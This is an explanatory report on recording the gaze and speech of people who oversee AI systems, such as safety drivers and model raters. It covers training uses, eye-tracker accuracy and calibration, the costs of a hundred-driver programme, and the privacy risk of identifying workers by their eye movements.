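# Recording the gaze and speech of people who oversee AI systems: cost, privacy and workplace surveillance

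## What is recorded when an overseer's gaze and speech are captured, and why?

An overseer is a person who watches an AI system act or judges its output, and can stop, correct or score it. Some overseers are paid. Safety drivers sit in self-driving test cars and take control when the car is about to make a mistake. Raters compare or score the output of models such as chatbots, and companies train the models on those ratings. Other overseers are unpaid, such as car owners supervising a driver-assistance system.

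An intervention is the moment when an overseer takes over, stops the system or corrects it. A system that learns by imitating people is trained mostly on the situations that competent people get into. When it runs on its own, it makes mistakes and ends up in situations that the original data barely cover. Developers want interventions as training data because they happen in those situations and show how a person responded to the problem.

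The collections can be large. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, further trained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each time a driver took control, the car saved data from thirty seconds before the takeover to thirty seconds after. The model's success rate in reconstructed traffic scenes rose from 70.87% to 81.60%, compared with 75.30% when it was trained simply to copy the recorded driving. Drivers often take over too late or when the car's plan was fine, a known weakness of such data that Ren and colleagues designed their method to account for.

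An overseer may also step in because of a hidden cue, which is something the system cannot observe and so is missing from the data it learns from. Recording where overseers look and what they say is meant to recover some of these cues. It also requires pointing a camera at a worker's eyes and leaving a microphone on in the workplace, which leads to arguments over cost, privacy and surveillance.

### A car brakes for a glance

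Suppose a test car is driving itself down a city street at 50 km/h. A pedestrian standing at the kerb beside a parked van looks up at the car for a fraction of a second. The safety driver brakes, taking the look to mean that the pedestrian is about to cross, but the pedestrian stays put and waves the car on.

The driver's reading was reasonable. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), an observational study of drivers and pedestrians, found that in more than 90% of cases pedestrians at the point of crossing used some form of attention to communicate their intention, most often by looking towards the approaching vehicle. Drivers also respond to being looked at. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* describes a field experiment with 2,560 drivers in which student helpers either stared at the driver's face or looked just above the driver's head. According to *Conditions that influence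 drivers’…*, 67.7% of drivers stopped when the helper stared at them, and 55.1% stopped when the helper did not.

The car is less able to notice a glance. Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues (2021), in *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?*, point out that eye contact can be quick and subtle, and that at typical distances a camera may not be able to make out the pupils. They instead trained a detector on body posture, which worked well on their test images. A car could therefore in principle detect some glances, but the car in this example has no such detector.

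In the data that Ren and colleagues used, a takeover record holds the sensor readings, information about the scenario, the model's outputs and the human's correction. They list neither the driver's gaze nor a stated reason for the takeover. A log of this kind would show a pedestrian standing still, a model planning to drive on and a person braking hard, but not what prompted the person to brake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn to act in the physical world, recommends that intervention records include this trigger along with the proposed action, the executed action and the outcome.

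A model trained on this log could learn to brake for parked vans or for anyone standing at a kerb. An engineer reviewing the log might see no reason for the braking and class it as a needless takeover, because needless takeovers look the same in the log.

Researchers in imitation learning (training a system to copy expert behaviour) have studied this problem more generally. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates what only the expert observes, such as a hidden cue, from noise that the expert does not observe either. In its experiments on a toy problem, algorithms that treated the two as the same failed to imitate the expert correctly.

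Some hidden cues do no damage, however. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to a car horn while the learning system has no microphone. If the system's cameras cover the sides and rear of the car, it can still learn to drive properly because it can see the other vehicles. Without the side cameras, this is no longer guaranteed. A cue therefore matters most when nothing else in the data can replace it, as seems likely with a brief look from a motionless pedestrian.

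### What gaze and speech could add

A gaze record would show that the driver was looking at the pedestrian's face just before braking, which makes it much less likely that the van was the reason.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) developed one way to use recorded gaze in training. Their motivating example is a car that learns to brake when its own dashboard brake light comes on, because the light and the braking always occur together in the training images. The images also show the real cause, a traffic light, but nothing in the training leads the system to prefer it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues stored a pair of gaze coordinates for each video frame and turned each pair into a soft-edged spot, to allow for measurement error and the width of sharp vision. They then blended in fainter spots from the frames just before and after, producing a mask that is bright where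 the person was looking.

Training then minimises a sum of two penalties:

L = L_action + λ · L_gaze

The first penalty grows when the model's action differs from the person's. The second, weighted by λ, is the squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of where the network's activity is concentrated. The method needs gaze only during training, so the finished system can run without an eye tracker. With 71 minutes of expert driving in a simulator, its improvement over plain imitation was 76% larger than the next best method's.

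The braking example is harder than the dashboard light one because the images may not show the true cause. A gaze mask could direct the model's attention to the pedestrian, but if the face is a blur of six pixels, the model still cannot learn what a glance looks like. The gaze record would then be more useful to the engineers, who would know which part of the scene to examine and might decide that the car needs a sharper camera.

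A spoken reason can supply what the gaze coordinates leave out. "He looked straight at me, I thought he was going to cross" gives both the cue and the driver's interpretation of it. Speech also covers cues that have no location in the picture, such as a horn or a smell of burning. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected such explanations from 35 experienced drivers and driving instructors in Brisbane, for 2,050 events. A researcher in the front seat asked for the reason only once the manoeuvre was over and it was safe to talk. For events that had to wait, or where the first answer had too little detail, the driver watched a 15-second clip after the drive and explained then. These later explanations were longer, with a median of 19 words against 13.

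Companies also collect reasons. Wayve, a self-driving company, trained its LINGO-1 model on commentary its expert drivers gave as they drove. Tesla asks its customers for their reasons. An update in late April 2026 kept a prompt on the screen after every takeover until the driver tapped one of four labels (Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical) or recorded a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*. None of those labels would record the pedestrian's glance. A voice note could, but some drivers told Electrek that they tap a label at random to clear the screen.

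A record of the braking example would need the takeover, the gaze and the words to come from one person on one occasion. Recordings rarely combine them. The NARRATE drivers gave their own reasons, but they were driving manually and nobody recorded their gaze. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) pairs drivers' gaze with reasons for their manoeuvres, but annotators chose the reasons from set lists while watching the videos. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) attaches explanations to takeovers, but the "expert" that takes over is a computer program.

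Even then, the evidence would be imperfect. People can attend to things they are not looking at (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*), and a stated reason is only the person's own account.

### The parts of a recording

A full recording has several streams, and they differ a good deal in how much they help with the original question.

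| Part | What it contains | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze points | Estimates of where the person is looking, on a screen or in a scene, many times a second | A cluster on the pedestrian's face shortly before the braking |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil, which varies with light and with mental effort | Perhaps a slight widening, hard to separate from a change in the light |
| Eye images | The close-up pictures from which software computes gaze and pupil size | Nothing new, though engineers need them if they want to recompute the gaze later |
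| Scene video | Video of what lies in front of the overseer | The pedestrian, the kerb and the van |
| Audio | The overseer's speech and every other sound in the cab | The driver's remark about the pedestrian |
| Time stamps | The moment of each sample | The order of events: the look, the braking, the remark |

A gaze point is only a pair of numbers, so scene video is needed to show what was at that spot at that instant. The gaze and video clocks must also be synchronised. At 50 km/h a car covers about seven metres in half a second, so if the gaze record runs half a second late, the driver may appear to have been looking at something else. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues used a satellite timing signal to synchronise their vehicle's sensors.

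Most eye trackers that need to be precise use a camera and infrared light, and they work roughly like this:

1. Small lamps shine near-infrared light on the eye. It is almost invisible to the person, and it lets the camera work in the dark.
2. A camera photographs the eye, usually somewhere between tens and hundreds of times a second. In each picture the pupil is a dark disc, and the lamps leave bright spots on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye.
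3. Software locates the centre of the pupil and the bright spots, and measures the offset between them. When the eye turns, this offset changes. When the head shifts a little, pupil and spots move together and the offset stays nearly the same, so the software can tell a turning eye from a moving head.
4. The software converts the offset into a direction of gaze. Eyes differ in shape, so it first needs a calibration, in which the person looks at a few known targets.
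5. The system works out where that direction meets the screen or the scene video, and stores the position with a time stamp.

The main gaze recorders are glasses and fixed trackers. Glasses carry the eye cameras and a forward-facing scene camera on one frame. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, used a pair to record people at Toyota moving cutlery from place to place. A tracker on a dashboard or under a monitor leaves the face free, but in a car someone has to match its coordinates to a separate scene camera. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) reports this kind of matching for 35 drivers, with 373,488 pairs of face and scene images. The aim was to train a network that estimates gaze from pictures of the driver's face and the road, so a software update may turn a camera installed for another reason into a rough eye tracker.

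Eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to the next (a saccade). People take in visual detail mainly during fixations, so researchers usually extract those from the raw gaze points and set the saccades aside.

Recording gaze takes no extra work from the expert, because people move their eyes anyway. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore call gaze a "freely available data source", but this description leaves out the equipment and what else the recording captures about the person.

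### Three uses for the same sensors

A camera that faces an overseer can serve quite different purposes, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

The recordings described so far are for research. Engineers want to know what prompted an intervention, so they need detailed gaze data, video of the scene and preferably the driver's words, and they must keep all of it long enough to train models on it.

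Safety monitoring has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a person is paying attention at that moment. Driver state monitoring, which uses in-cab cameras and software to look for distraction or drowsiness, can do this in real time without storing any gaze points. Important decisions can still depend on this check. In its *Article 39* application for exemptions from a vehicle regulation, Tesla asked that its system be allowed to stop reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, provided that visual monitoring of the driver is possible.

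In performance management, the employer uses the data to judge the worker. A supervisor might compare how often two safety drivers look at their phones, or check whether a rater read an answer before scoring it.

Most disputes about recording overseers arise when data collected for one of these uses is put to another. A driver may be happy to help engineers understand a braking event but object when the same file is used in a disciplinary hearing. Ordinary takeover logs are already used in a similar way. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies. Development teams used the takeover records to find defects in the cars. After an accident, one driver said, the company would use monitoring data and system records to decide whether the car or the driver was at fault. Eight of the 26 said their company would punish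 or dismiss them for an accident. Another driver explained that blame might be lighter if the car had been driving itself, unless the driver had been distracted, asleep or on the phone. Takeover logs are weak evidence of whether a driver was paying attention, and a gaze record would be more direct evidence.

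## What does it cost to record one overseer, and then a hundred?

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze freely available, but they also write that it may be costly to collect and can be noisy when the person works in an open environment. The price of an eye tracker is easy to look up. The costs of calibration, storage and working out what the person was looking at are harder to estimate, and they grow with every hour of recording. All of these costs depend on how far the recorded gaze point can be from where the person was actually looking.

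### How large is an error of one degree?

Makers state an eye tracker's accuracy in degrees of visual angle, meaning the size of the error as seen from the eye. According to *AGIL* (2018), an early paper on training game-playing systems with human gaze, an error of 0.44° covers half the width of a finger at arm's length. A short formula turns the angle into a distance:

error = distance × tan(angle)

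In *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded people playing Atari games 78.7 cm from a screen that was 64.6 cm wide and 1,280 pixels across. At that distance, a gaze error of 1° is about 1.4 cm on the screen, or 27 pixels. For a driver looking at something 30 m away, the same error is about half a metre, roughly the width of a pedestrian.

In the braking example, a face about 16 cm wide takes up only 0.3° at 30 m. A good pair of eye-tracking glasses has a typical error of 1.3°, so the recorded gaze point could easily land 70 cm to one side, on the parked van. The error shrinks to the width of a face only at about seven metres. From further away, the gaze record would show only that the driver was looking towards that part of the kerb.

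Taking more samples of the same look would not reduce the error much. Baumann and Dierkes (2023) tested glasses made by Pupil Labs in *Neon Accuracy Test Report* and put the sample-to-sample noise at about 0.3°. Most of the error therefore stays the same while the person looks at one spot, so averaging cannot remove it.

The glasses' own video also has limited resolution. Their scene camera captures 1,600 pixels across 103°, according to Pupil Labs' *Neon Accuracy Test Report* (2026), which corrected the figure in an earlier version. At 30 m, a face in that video is about five pixels wide.

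### Prices and accuracy

iMotions' *Comprehensive Guide to Eye Tracker Prices*, a 2026 guide from a company that resells trackers, gives a range from just under $1,000 to more than $70,000. Screen-based trackers are usually at the low end and glasses at the top. The guide is vague about individual models, which it explains by academic discounts, fluctuating prices and makers that do not publish them.

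Laboratories that need precision often use a research desktop tracker, which sits under a monitor and measures where on the screen a person is looking. The best eye trackers of any type cost more than $10,000, but simpler research models cost less. Tobii describes its 60 Hz Pro Spark as its smallest and most affordable tracker, and *Tri-Cam* (Yang, 2024) gave its price as $3,300. *A new comprehensive eye-tracking test battery concurrently evaluating the Pupil Labs glasses* (Ehinger et al., 2019) measured an average error of 0.57° with the EyeLink 1000, a high-end desktop tracker.

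Glasses suit a car better because they have their own scene camera. Pupil Labs' *Neon* page lists prices from €6,250, or €5,515 for universities. American buyers pay 20% more to cover currency conversion and import tariffs, according to OpenBCI's *Pupil Labs* page. Even with that increase, the starting price is well below the $20,000 to $40,000 that *A review of the low-cost eye-tracking systems for 2010-2020* (Rakhmatulin, 2020) listed for commercial eye-tracking glasses.

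Baumann and Dierkes tested the Neon glasses on 206 people, none of whom had contributed data to the gaze software. With targets 1.3 m away, the median error was 1.8° before any correction and 1.3° after a simple one. These figures come from the glasses' maker. *Independent Comparative Evaluation of the Pupil Neon* gives 0.9° to 1.8° as typical for wearable trackers, but that range is based partly on Baumann and Dierkes's report.

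Consumer screen trackers cost between $100 and $1,000. iMotions gives the Gazepoint GP3 as an example but does not generally recommend such devices for advanced research. The GP3 is related to the GP3 HD, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues mounted under their monitor. Rakhmatulin lists the GP3's accuracy as 0.5°, no worse than that of trackers costing fifty times as much, but warns that such figures are nominal and that researchers have tested only a few of the devices.

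An ordinary webcam costs $10 to $20 (Yang, 2024), or nothing if the laptop already has one. Vendors report fairly good accuracy. Noldus measured an average error of 1.8° with its webcam software, compared with 0.51° for a Tobii desktop tracker. iMotions' *WebET 3.0 Validation Study* (2023) tested 255 people around the world in ordinary conditions. More than half had an error of 2° or less, but a large minority did worse, and iMotions' *Webcam Eye Tracking Validation Study* recommends accepting data with errors of up to 5.5°. In academic work, *MAGE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated gaze from ordinary colour images with errors of 3.5° to 5.1°, depending on the test set, and beat the earlier methods it was compared with.

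Webcams are also slow. They rarely take more than 30 pictures a second, and some users have reported effects appearing a second late, according to *Improving Webcam Eye-Tracking*.

| Equipment | Price | Typical error | On a screen 60 cm away | At 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research desktop tracker | $3,300 (2024) to over $10,000 | 0.5–0.6° | 0.5–0.6 cm | 0.3 m |
| Wearable glasses | From €6,250 | 1.3–1.8° | 1.4–1.9 cm | 0.7–0.9 m |
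| Consumer screen tracker | $100–1,000 | 0.5° (nominal) | 0.5 cm | 0.3 m |
| Ordinary webcam | $10–20 (2024) | 1.8–5.1° | 1.9–5.4 cm | 0.9–2.7 m |

For the screen trackers, the last column is only a comparison, because a device under a monitor cannot follow a driver's view of the road.

Yang's test suggests that an expensive eye tracker loses much of its advantage once people stop sitting still. He let 21 people sit and move as they liked in front of a monitor. At 50 cm, the Pro Spark missed by 1.95 cm on average, or about 2.2°, and a set of three $10 webcams missed by 2.06 cm. However, Yang was testing a system of his own design, and the Pro Spark is not the model that Noldus used.

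Lines of text on a typical screen are about half a centimetre apart. At its best, a desktop tracker can roughly identify which line a rater is reading. A webcam with an error of 1.8° is off by nearly four lines, so it could show that the rater looked at the left-hand answer and skipped the right-hand one, but not whether the rater noticed a wrong date in the second sentence.

### Calibration, step by step

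A camera can see which way the pupil points, but people do not look exactly along that line. The angle between the eye's optical axis and its true line of sight differs from person to person, as Huang and colleagues explain, so software that works for an average eye is wrong for most individual ones. Calibration measures the difference. On a desktop tracker it goes roughly like this:

1. An operator seats the person at the right distance and checks that the camera has a clear view of the eyes.
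2. A target appears at a known place on the screen. The person looks at it, and the software stores the position of the pupil relative to the bright spots on the cornea. Call this pair of numbers (u, v).
3. The target moves and the person follows. *Strategic Gaze* (2026), a study of people playing a digital game, used nine positions. Ehinger et al. used 13, and Zhang and colleagues used 16.
4. The software fits a formula that converts (u, v) into a position on the screen. A common form for the horizontal position is x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v², with a second formula for the vertical position. Each has six unknown coefficients, so six targets are the bare minimum and extra ones reduce the effect of a bad look.
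5. The person looks at a set of targets again, and the software measures how far its estimates are from them.
6. If the error is too large, the operator starts over. *Strategic Gaze* repeated the procedure when the average error exceeded 1° or more than 10% of the data was missing. Ehinger et al. set limits of 0.5° for the desktop tracker and 1.5° for a pair of glasses.

The Neon works without calibration, as Pupil Labs advertises, using a neural network trained on many people's eyes. But Baumann and Dierkes tested a light form of calibration that makes it more accurate. They averaged the difference between the estimated and true positions of each person's first 16 usable targets, then subtracted that average from all later estimates. At 30 m, this reduces the typical miss from 94 cm to 68 cm, so a company recording drivers would probably want to do it.

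A car has no large screen for showing targets. Huang and colleagues developed a procedure that doesn't need one. People look into the camera lens while moving their heads, and the software collects about 100 pictures per person. A driver could do something similar in a parked car, or look at marks on a depot wall.

### Drift and lost data

Calibration becomes less accurate as glasses slide down the nose and people slump, because the formula no longer fits the position of the eye. Makers usually measure accuracy right after calibration, which Pupil Labs describes as the best point in a session.

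Ehinger et al. measured the decline in accuracy by putting an older pair of Pupil Labs glasses on people sitting in front of the EyeLink, a desktop tracker. The glasses' error grew from 0.82° to roughly 1.1° in about four and a half minutes, an increase of 30%. The EyeLink's error grew by only 0.06° over the same period. If a safety driver had worn those glasses, their calibration would have degraded within the first few minutes of the drive.

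Direct sunlight used to cause heavy data loss in wearable eye trackers, but newer glasses handle it better. For a second test of the Neon, Baumann and Dierkes recruited 402 people from 53 countries and asked them to shift the glasses on their faces between short recordings. Some recordings were made indoors and others outdoors, often in direct sunlight. The median gaze error differed by only 0.2° to 0.4° between the two settings.

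Some data goes missing, even in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues recorded 117.07 hours of play with an eye tracker that took 1,000 samples a second, which should have produced about 421 million samples, but they report only 329 million usable ones. If the tracker ran throughout, about 22% were lost to blinks, looks away from the screen and tracking failures.

Studies also lose whole recordings or participants. Weber, Zell and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze-based Object Detection in the Wild*, had to discard one of 15 recordings because a participant had not looked at the calibration marker properly. Ehinger et al. accepted nobody who wore glasses and still excluded 11 of the 26 people they recruited, six because they did not reach the required calibration accuracy and five because of software failures.

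Yang notes that spectacles interfere with eye tracking because the lenses reflect light into the camera and the frames can cover part of the eye. Differences between eyes also matter. In the Neon test, the median error barely changed with age, make-up, contact lenses or the distance between the eyes. But before correction, about a fifth of the people had an error of 3° or more, which is over 1.5 m at a distance of 30 m. Correction helped most of them, and 94% then had an error below 2°.

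A researcher can send home someone whose eyes are difficult to track, but an employer with a hundred safety drivers would find that harder. Its data would come mainly from the drivers whose eyes the equipment tracks well.

Vibration is a bigger unknown, because neither Ehinger et al. nor Baumann and Dierkes tested their trackers in a moving vehicle. Baumann and Dierkes had to drop 5.6% of their targets because people moved their heads, even with a chinrest. A driver on a rough road has no chinrest, checks the mirrors constantly and may wear the glasses for hours. Long use creates other problems. *Independent Comparative Evaluation of the Pupil Neon* lists overheating among the weaknesses of wearable trackers, and the Neon runs for at most four hours on a charge.

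### What good conditions look like

*Atari-HEAD* is still a standard source of gaze data for research on learning from people. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) used it seven years after its release. The data are very accurate, with an average error of 0.40° at the end of a session. The way Zhang and colleagues achieved this explains why few others have matched it.

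Only four people played, all amateurs who already knew the games. They played 471 sessions across 20 games. Each session lasted 15 minutes and began with a 16-point calibration. At the end, they looked at the same 16 points again so that the researchers could measure how much accuracy the gaze tracking had lost. The players then had to rest for at least 15 minutes, so every hour of data required at least an hour of rest.

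Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second, but here the game also paused on each frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down made it run continuously at 20 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues did this partly because people take about a quarter of a second to react, so in a game at full speed the recorded action belongs to an earlier picture. In one example from Breakout, the player's move came 287 milliseconds late, by which time 17 frames had passed and the ball was gone. Pausing also gave players time to look at everything relevant before they acted. One simple situation took a single fixation and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds. Pausing also helped players relax, and relaxed players blink less, which leaves fewer gaps in the data.

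None of this applies on a road. A car at 50 km/h travels four metres in 287 milliseconds, and the driver cannot stop the traffic to look around. Anyone working backwards from the moment of braking has to guess which of the last few looks mattered. Bright sun and dark underpasses change pupil size and the quality of the eye images, and nobody recalibrates the tracker every quarter of an hour.

Rating work is closer to laboratory conditions, because the rater sits at a screen and the text stays put until the rater has finished with it. But a shift lasts for hours, the rater may be working at a kitchen table in front of a window, and no technician is there to notice if the eye tracker slips. An employer who copied the rest periods in *Atari-HEAD* would get at most three hours of recording from a six-hour shift.

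Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded their own players because early experiments with the *Atari-HEAD* data gave poor results, possibly because the play was not good enough. They told participants to look only at the monitor, and discarded every episode in which someone was distracted or performed badly. That makes sense when the aim is to teach a system to drive well, but a company interested in interventions would have to keep those episodes, because a late takeover may be what it wants to understand.

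### An illustrative budget for a hundred drivers

Suppose a company gives Neon-style glasses to 100 safety drivers, who each record six hours a day for 250 days a year. That makes 1,500 hours per driver and 150,000 hours in total, nearly 1,300 times the size of *Atari-HEAD*. The figures below are illustrative.

The amount of data depends on the equipment's settings. Gaze at 200 samples a second and 50 bytes a sample comes to 36 MB an hour. Speech needs 16,000 two-byte samples a second, and reasonably sharp video needs about 8 megabits a second. The raw eye images, uncompressed at one byte per pixel, take up far more space than everything else. Each is only 192 × 192 pixels, but there are two cameras, each taking 200 images a second.

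| Recording | Per hour | One driver, one year | 100 drivers, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze points | 36 MB | 54 GB | 5.4 TB |
| Audio | 115 MB | 173 GB | 17 TB |
| Scene video | 3.6 GB | 5.4 TB | 540 TB |
| Raw eye images | 53 GB | 80 TB | 7,960 TB |

The Neon can store more than 25 hours of recordings, according to Child Mind Research's *Wearable Eye tracker*, so each driver would also have to transfer them about once a week.

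People have to prepare the recordings before anyone can train a model on them. The streams are timed by different clocks, which drift apart. Ehinger et al. had to send shared signals to both of their recording computers, work out how fast the clocks were drifting apart, and correct for a further fixed delay of 10 milliseconds in the glasses. *PyNeon*, a software package for Neon recordings, exists largely because such data is difficult to align and combine. Once someone has set it up, software can do most of this work, but a person still has to check the result.

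The next step is to identify what each gaze point fell on. Weber and colleagues had participants walk around a university site looking at fire extinguishers, door signs, bicycles and other objects. About an hour of recording produced 102,620 video frames, of which 27,946 contained an object that someone had to mark with a box. The gaze points often missed the object even when the person had been looking straight at it. Annotators sometimes had to watch a whole sequence of images to work out what the target was.

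To compare the costs of these tasks, we assume that an hour of staff time costs €30, that storing a terabyte costs €20 a month, and that an annotator needs five seconds per frame. We also assume that road video contains as many frames to mark as Weber and colleagues' recordings. Real rates vary widely, but the items differ so much in cost that most of the ranking would stay the same at other rates.

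| Item | Basis | Staff hours | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 100 pairs at €6,250 | – | €625,000 |
| Storing gaze, audio and scene video | 563 TB for 12 months | – | €135,000 |
| Storing raw eye images | 7,960 TB for 12 months | – | €1.9 million |
| Calibration | Two 5-minute sessions per driver per day | 4,200 | €125,000 |
| Checking synchronisation | 5 minutes per driver per day | 2,100 | €62,500 |
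| Listening to all the audio | Once, at normal speed | 150,000 | €4.5 million |
| Matching gaze to objects by hand | 5 seconds for each frame with an object | 5.8 million | €175 million |

Matching gaze to objects is by far the largest cost. No company would do all the work by hand, because speech recognition can transcribe the audio and object detectors can find most cars and pedestrians in the video. But even if software did 99% of the matching, the remaining 1% would take people 58,000 hours and cost nearly three times as much as the glasses. Errors in the measured gaze point also make the software less reliable, because a program that reports whatever lies under that point will sometimes report a van when the driver was looking at a pedestrian.

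The company could instead examine only the interventions. If each driver intervenes once an hour, there would be 150,000 interventions. Spending five minutes on each to work out what the driver was looking at, and one minute to check the transcript of any spoken reason, would take 15,000 hours and cost €450,000. If the company deletes the raw eye images, the glasses would then be the largest single expense, and the whole programme would cost about €1.4 million, or €9 per hour of recording. Keeping the images would more than double the total.

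This budget makes calibration look cheap by optimistically assuming two sessions a day. A company that recalibrated every 15 minutes, as Zhang and colleagues did, would need 24 sessions in a six-hour day. At five minutes each, they would take two hours a day from every driver. Across all drivers, that comes to 50,000 hours and €1.5 million a year, and test cars would spend much of the day parked. Lost data would also raise the cost of each usable hour, from €9 to €12 if 22% of the gaze samples were unusable, as in *Atari-HEAD*.

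The table leaves out software licences, participant management and technical support, which *What an Eye Tracking Camera Price Really Covers* (Cellary, 2026) lists as costs. Recording the hundredth driver doesn't cost much less than recording the first, since each one needs a pair of glasses, a daily calibration and someone to go through the recordings. The company would save mainly on the software it has to build only once.

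Raters are cheaper to record. The computer already has the position of each word on the screen, so it can match gaze to text automatically, and a record of what was on the screen takes up much less space than video of a street. A webcam may cost the employer nothing. An employer could therefore record thousands of raters cheaply, but with errors of several lines of text, the recordings may show little more than whether the raters were looking at the screen.

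## What can recorded gaze and speech reveal about the overseer?

The errors described so far limit what engineers can learn about an intervention, but they do less to protect the person being recorded. If the glasses place every gaze point one degree too far to the left, the driver may seem to be looking at the van instead of the pedestrian, but the measured speed of each eye movement doesn't change. Software can recognise people by that speed, so a recording can identify the driver even when it doesn't show why they braked.

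### How software recognises a person by their eye movements

When two drivers glance from the road to the mirror, their eyes reach different top speeds and rest on the mirror for different lengths of time. They do so because of the eye muscles and the parts of the brain that control them, so people can do little to hide the differences. *Privacy Considerations for a Pervasive Eye Tracking World* (Liebling and Preibusch, 2014) gives this as a reason to treat gaze data with special care. People can disguise their voice or change how they type, but it is hard to hold back a quick glance and harder still to control the pupils.

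The simplest systems for telling people apart by their gaze use measurements that a researcher has picked, such as average speed, top speed and the share of time the eye spends moving fast. *Eye Know You Too* (Lohr and Komogortsev, 2022) instead trains a neural network to find the differences between people. The program turns gaze positions into horizontal and vertical speeds and cuts the recording into five-second pieces, and the network converts each piece into a list of 128 numbers. It was trained on recordings of 263 people to produce similar lists for pieces from the same person and different lists for pieces from different people.

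To compare two recordings, the program treats their lists, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. Whoever runs the program chooses a threshold above which two recordings count as a match. A low threshold produces false matches between different people, while a high one rejects recordings from the same person. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common.

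The network also works on people who were not in its training data. A company could buy a matcher trained on other people and use it on its own drivers after recording each of them for a few seconds.

### How accurate is it?

Lohr and Komogortsev tested their matcher on 59 people reading a text. With five seconds of reading from each of two sessions, about half an hour apart, the equal error rate was 3.7%, and the program correctly picked 53 of 58 people out of the whole group. With twenty seconds of reading, the equal error rate fell to 0.4%. The program also worked, though less accurately, when people just stared at a fixed point, with an equal error rate of 9.4%.

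Lohr and Komogortsev used recordings from an EyeLink, an eye tracker that no car has, which takes 1,000 samples a second. They then thinned out the data to test lower rates. At 125 samples a second, fewer than the 200 that Neon glasses take, the error for five seconds of reading was 8.8%. At 31 samples a second, about the speed of a webcam, it was 23%. With a full minute of data at that rate, the error fell to 5%, and a rater sits in front of the webcam for hours. The error with a real webcam would be higher, because its recordings are much less clean than thinned laboratory data.

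The largest study, *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, 2024), used recordings of 9,202 people in a virtual-reality headset and set aside 2,455 of them for testing. Each person followed a jumping dot for 20 seconds. The authentication error was 8.5% with data from one eye and 3.7% with both. It fell to 0.04% when the network also received the direction of each eye before calibration and trained for longer.

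That last improvement comes from the personal angle that calibration measures, which on its own gave an error of only 0.27%. A company that stores its drivers' calibration settings may therefore be storing an identifier without meaning to. However, these two figures are too good to expect in practice. Each person calibrated only once, so the two recordings being compared had identical settings. A driver who recalibrates every morning would get slightly different settings each time. Both recordings also came from a single session, which the researchers acknowledge may make their results optimistic.

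People's eye movements change over time, and studies disagree about how much harder this makes it to identify them. *GazeBaseVR* (Lohr, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) contains recordings of 407 students in a headset, some of whom returned for further rounds over 26 months. Grandhi and Samet (2025), in *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality*, trained several models on the first round. The models identified the right person up to 97% of the time on test data from the same round, but as little as 1.8% of the time on some tasks 26 months later. Lohr and Komogortsev's matcher stayed much more accurate on a different dataset, with errors of 6% to 9% over intervals of up to 37 months, although only 13 people were left by the end. They had trained it on recordings from several rounds, which probably made it rely on features that last.

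The ageing of recordings does little to protect people who still work at the company. Grandhi and Samet got back above 95% by adding newer recordings to the training data, and an employer that records every shift always has newer ones.

Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, reported a more alarming result from the same 407 students. A small, simple network identified people with 96.6% accuracy from 38 seconds of watching a video. They say they trained it on each person's first two sessions and tested it on the third, but the dataset's figures show that most of the students had no third session. Its 5,020 recordings of five tasks make 1,004 sessions. The first round accounts for 814 of these, at two per person, and the other 190 came in pairs from return visits, so at most about 95 people can have had a third session.

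The video may also have made the task easier. Lohr, Aziz and colleagues showed the same clip in the first session of every round, so anyone who returned for a third session had already seen it in their first. Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis divided each recording into 200 short portions, which lets the network learn where each person looked at each moment of that clip. It could not learn this from drivers, who do not see the same 38 seconds of traffic twice. When returning students read a new text, accuracy was only 57%. That is far above chance for a group of 407, and it is probably a better guide to how well the method could identify a rater.

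| Study | People tested | Recording | Time between recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr and Komogortsev | 59 | 5 s of reading | 30 minutes | 3.7% error |
| Same matcher, later rounds | 58, falling to 13 | 5 s of reading | Up to 37 months | 6–9% error |
| Same matcher, another dataset | 150 | 60 s following a dot | About a week | 2.7% error |
| Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev, one eye | 2,455 | 20 s following a dot | Same session | 8.5% error |
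| Same study, both eyes and calibration | 2,455 | 20 s following a dot | Same session | 0.04% error |
| Grandhi and Samet | 407 | 5 s, various tasks | Same round | Up to 97% identified |
| Same models, last round | Those who returned | 5 s, various tasks | 26 months | As low as 1.8% identified |
| Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis | At most about 95 of 407 | 38 s of video | Up to 26 months | 96.6% identified |

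The close-up eye images pose a separate risk because they may show the iris, whose pattern can identify a person without any analysis of eye movement. Whether the images are sharp enough for this depends on the camera. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev note that some trackers capture less iris detail in order to estimate gaze better or use less power.

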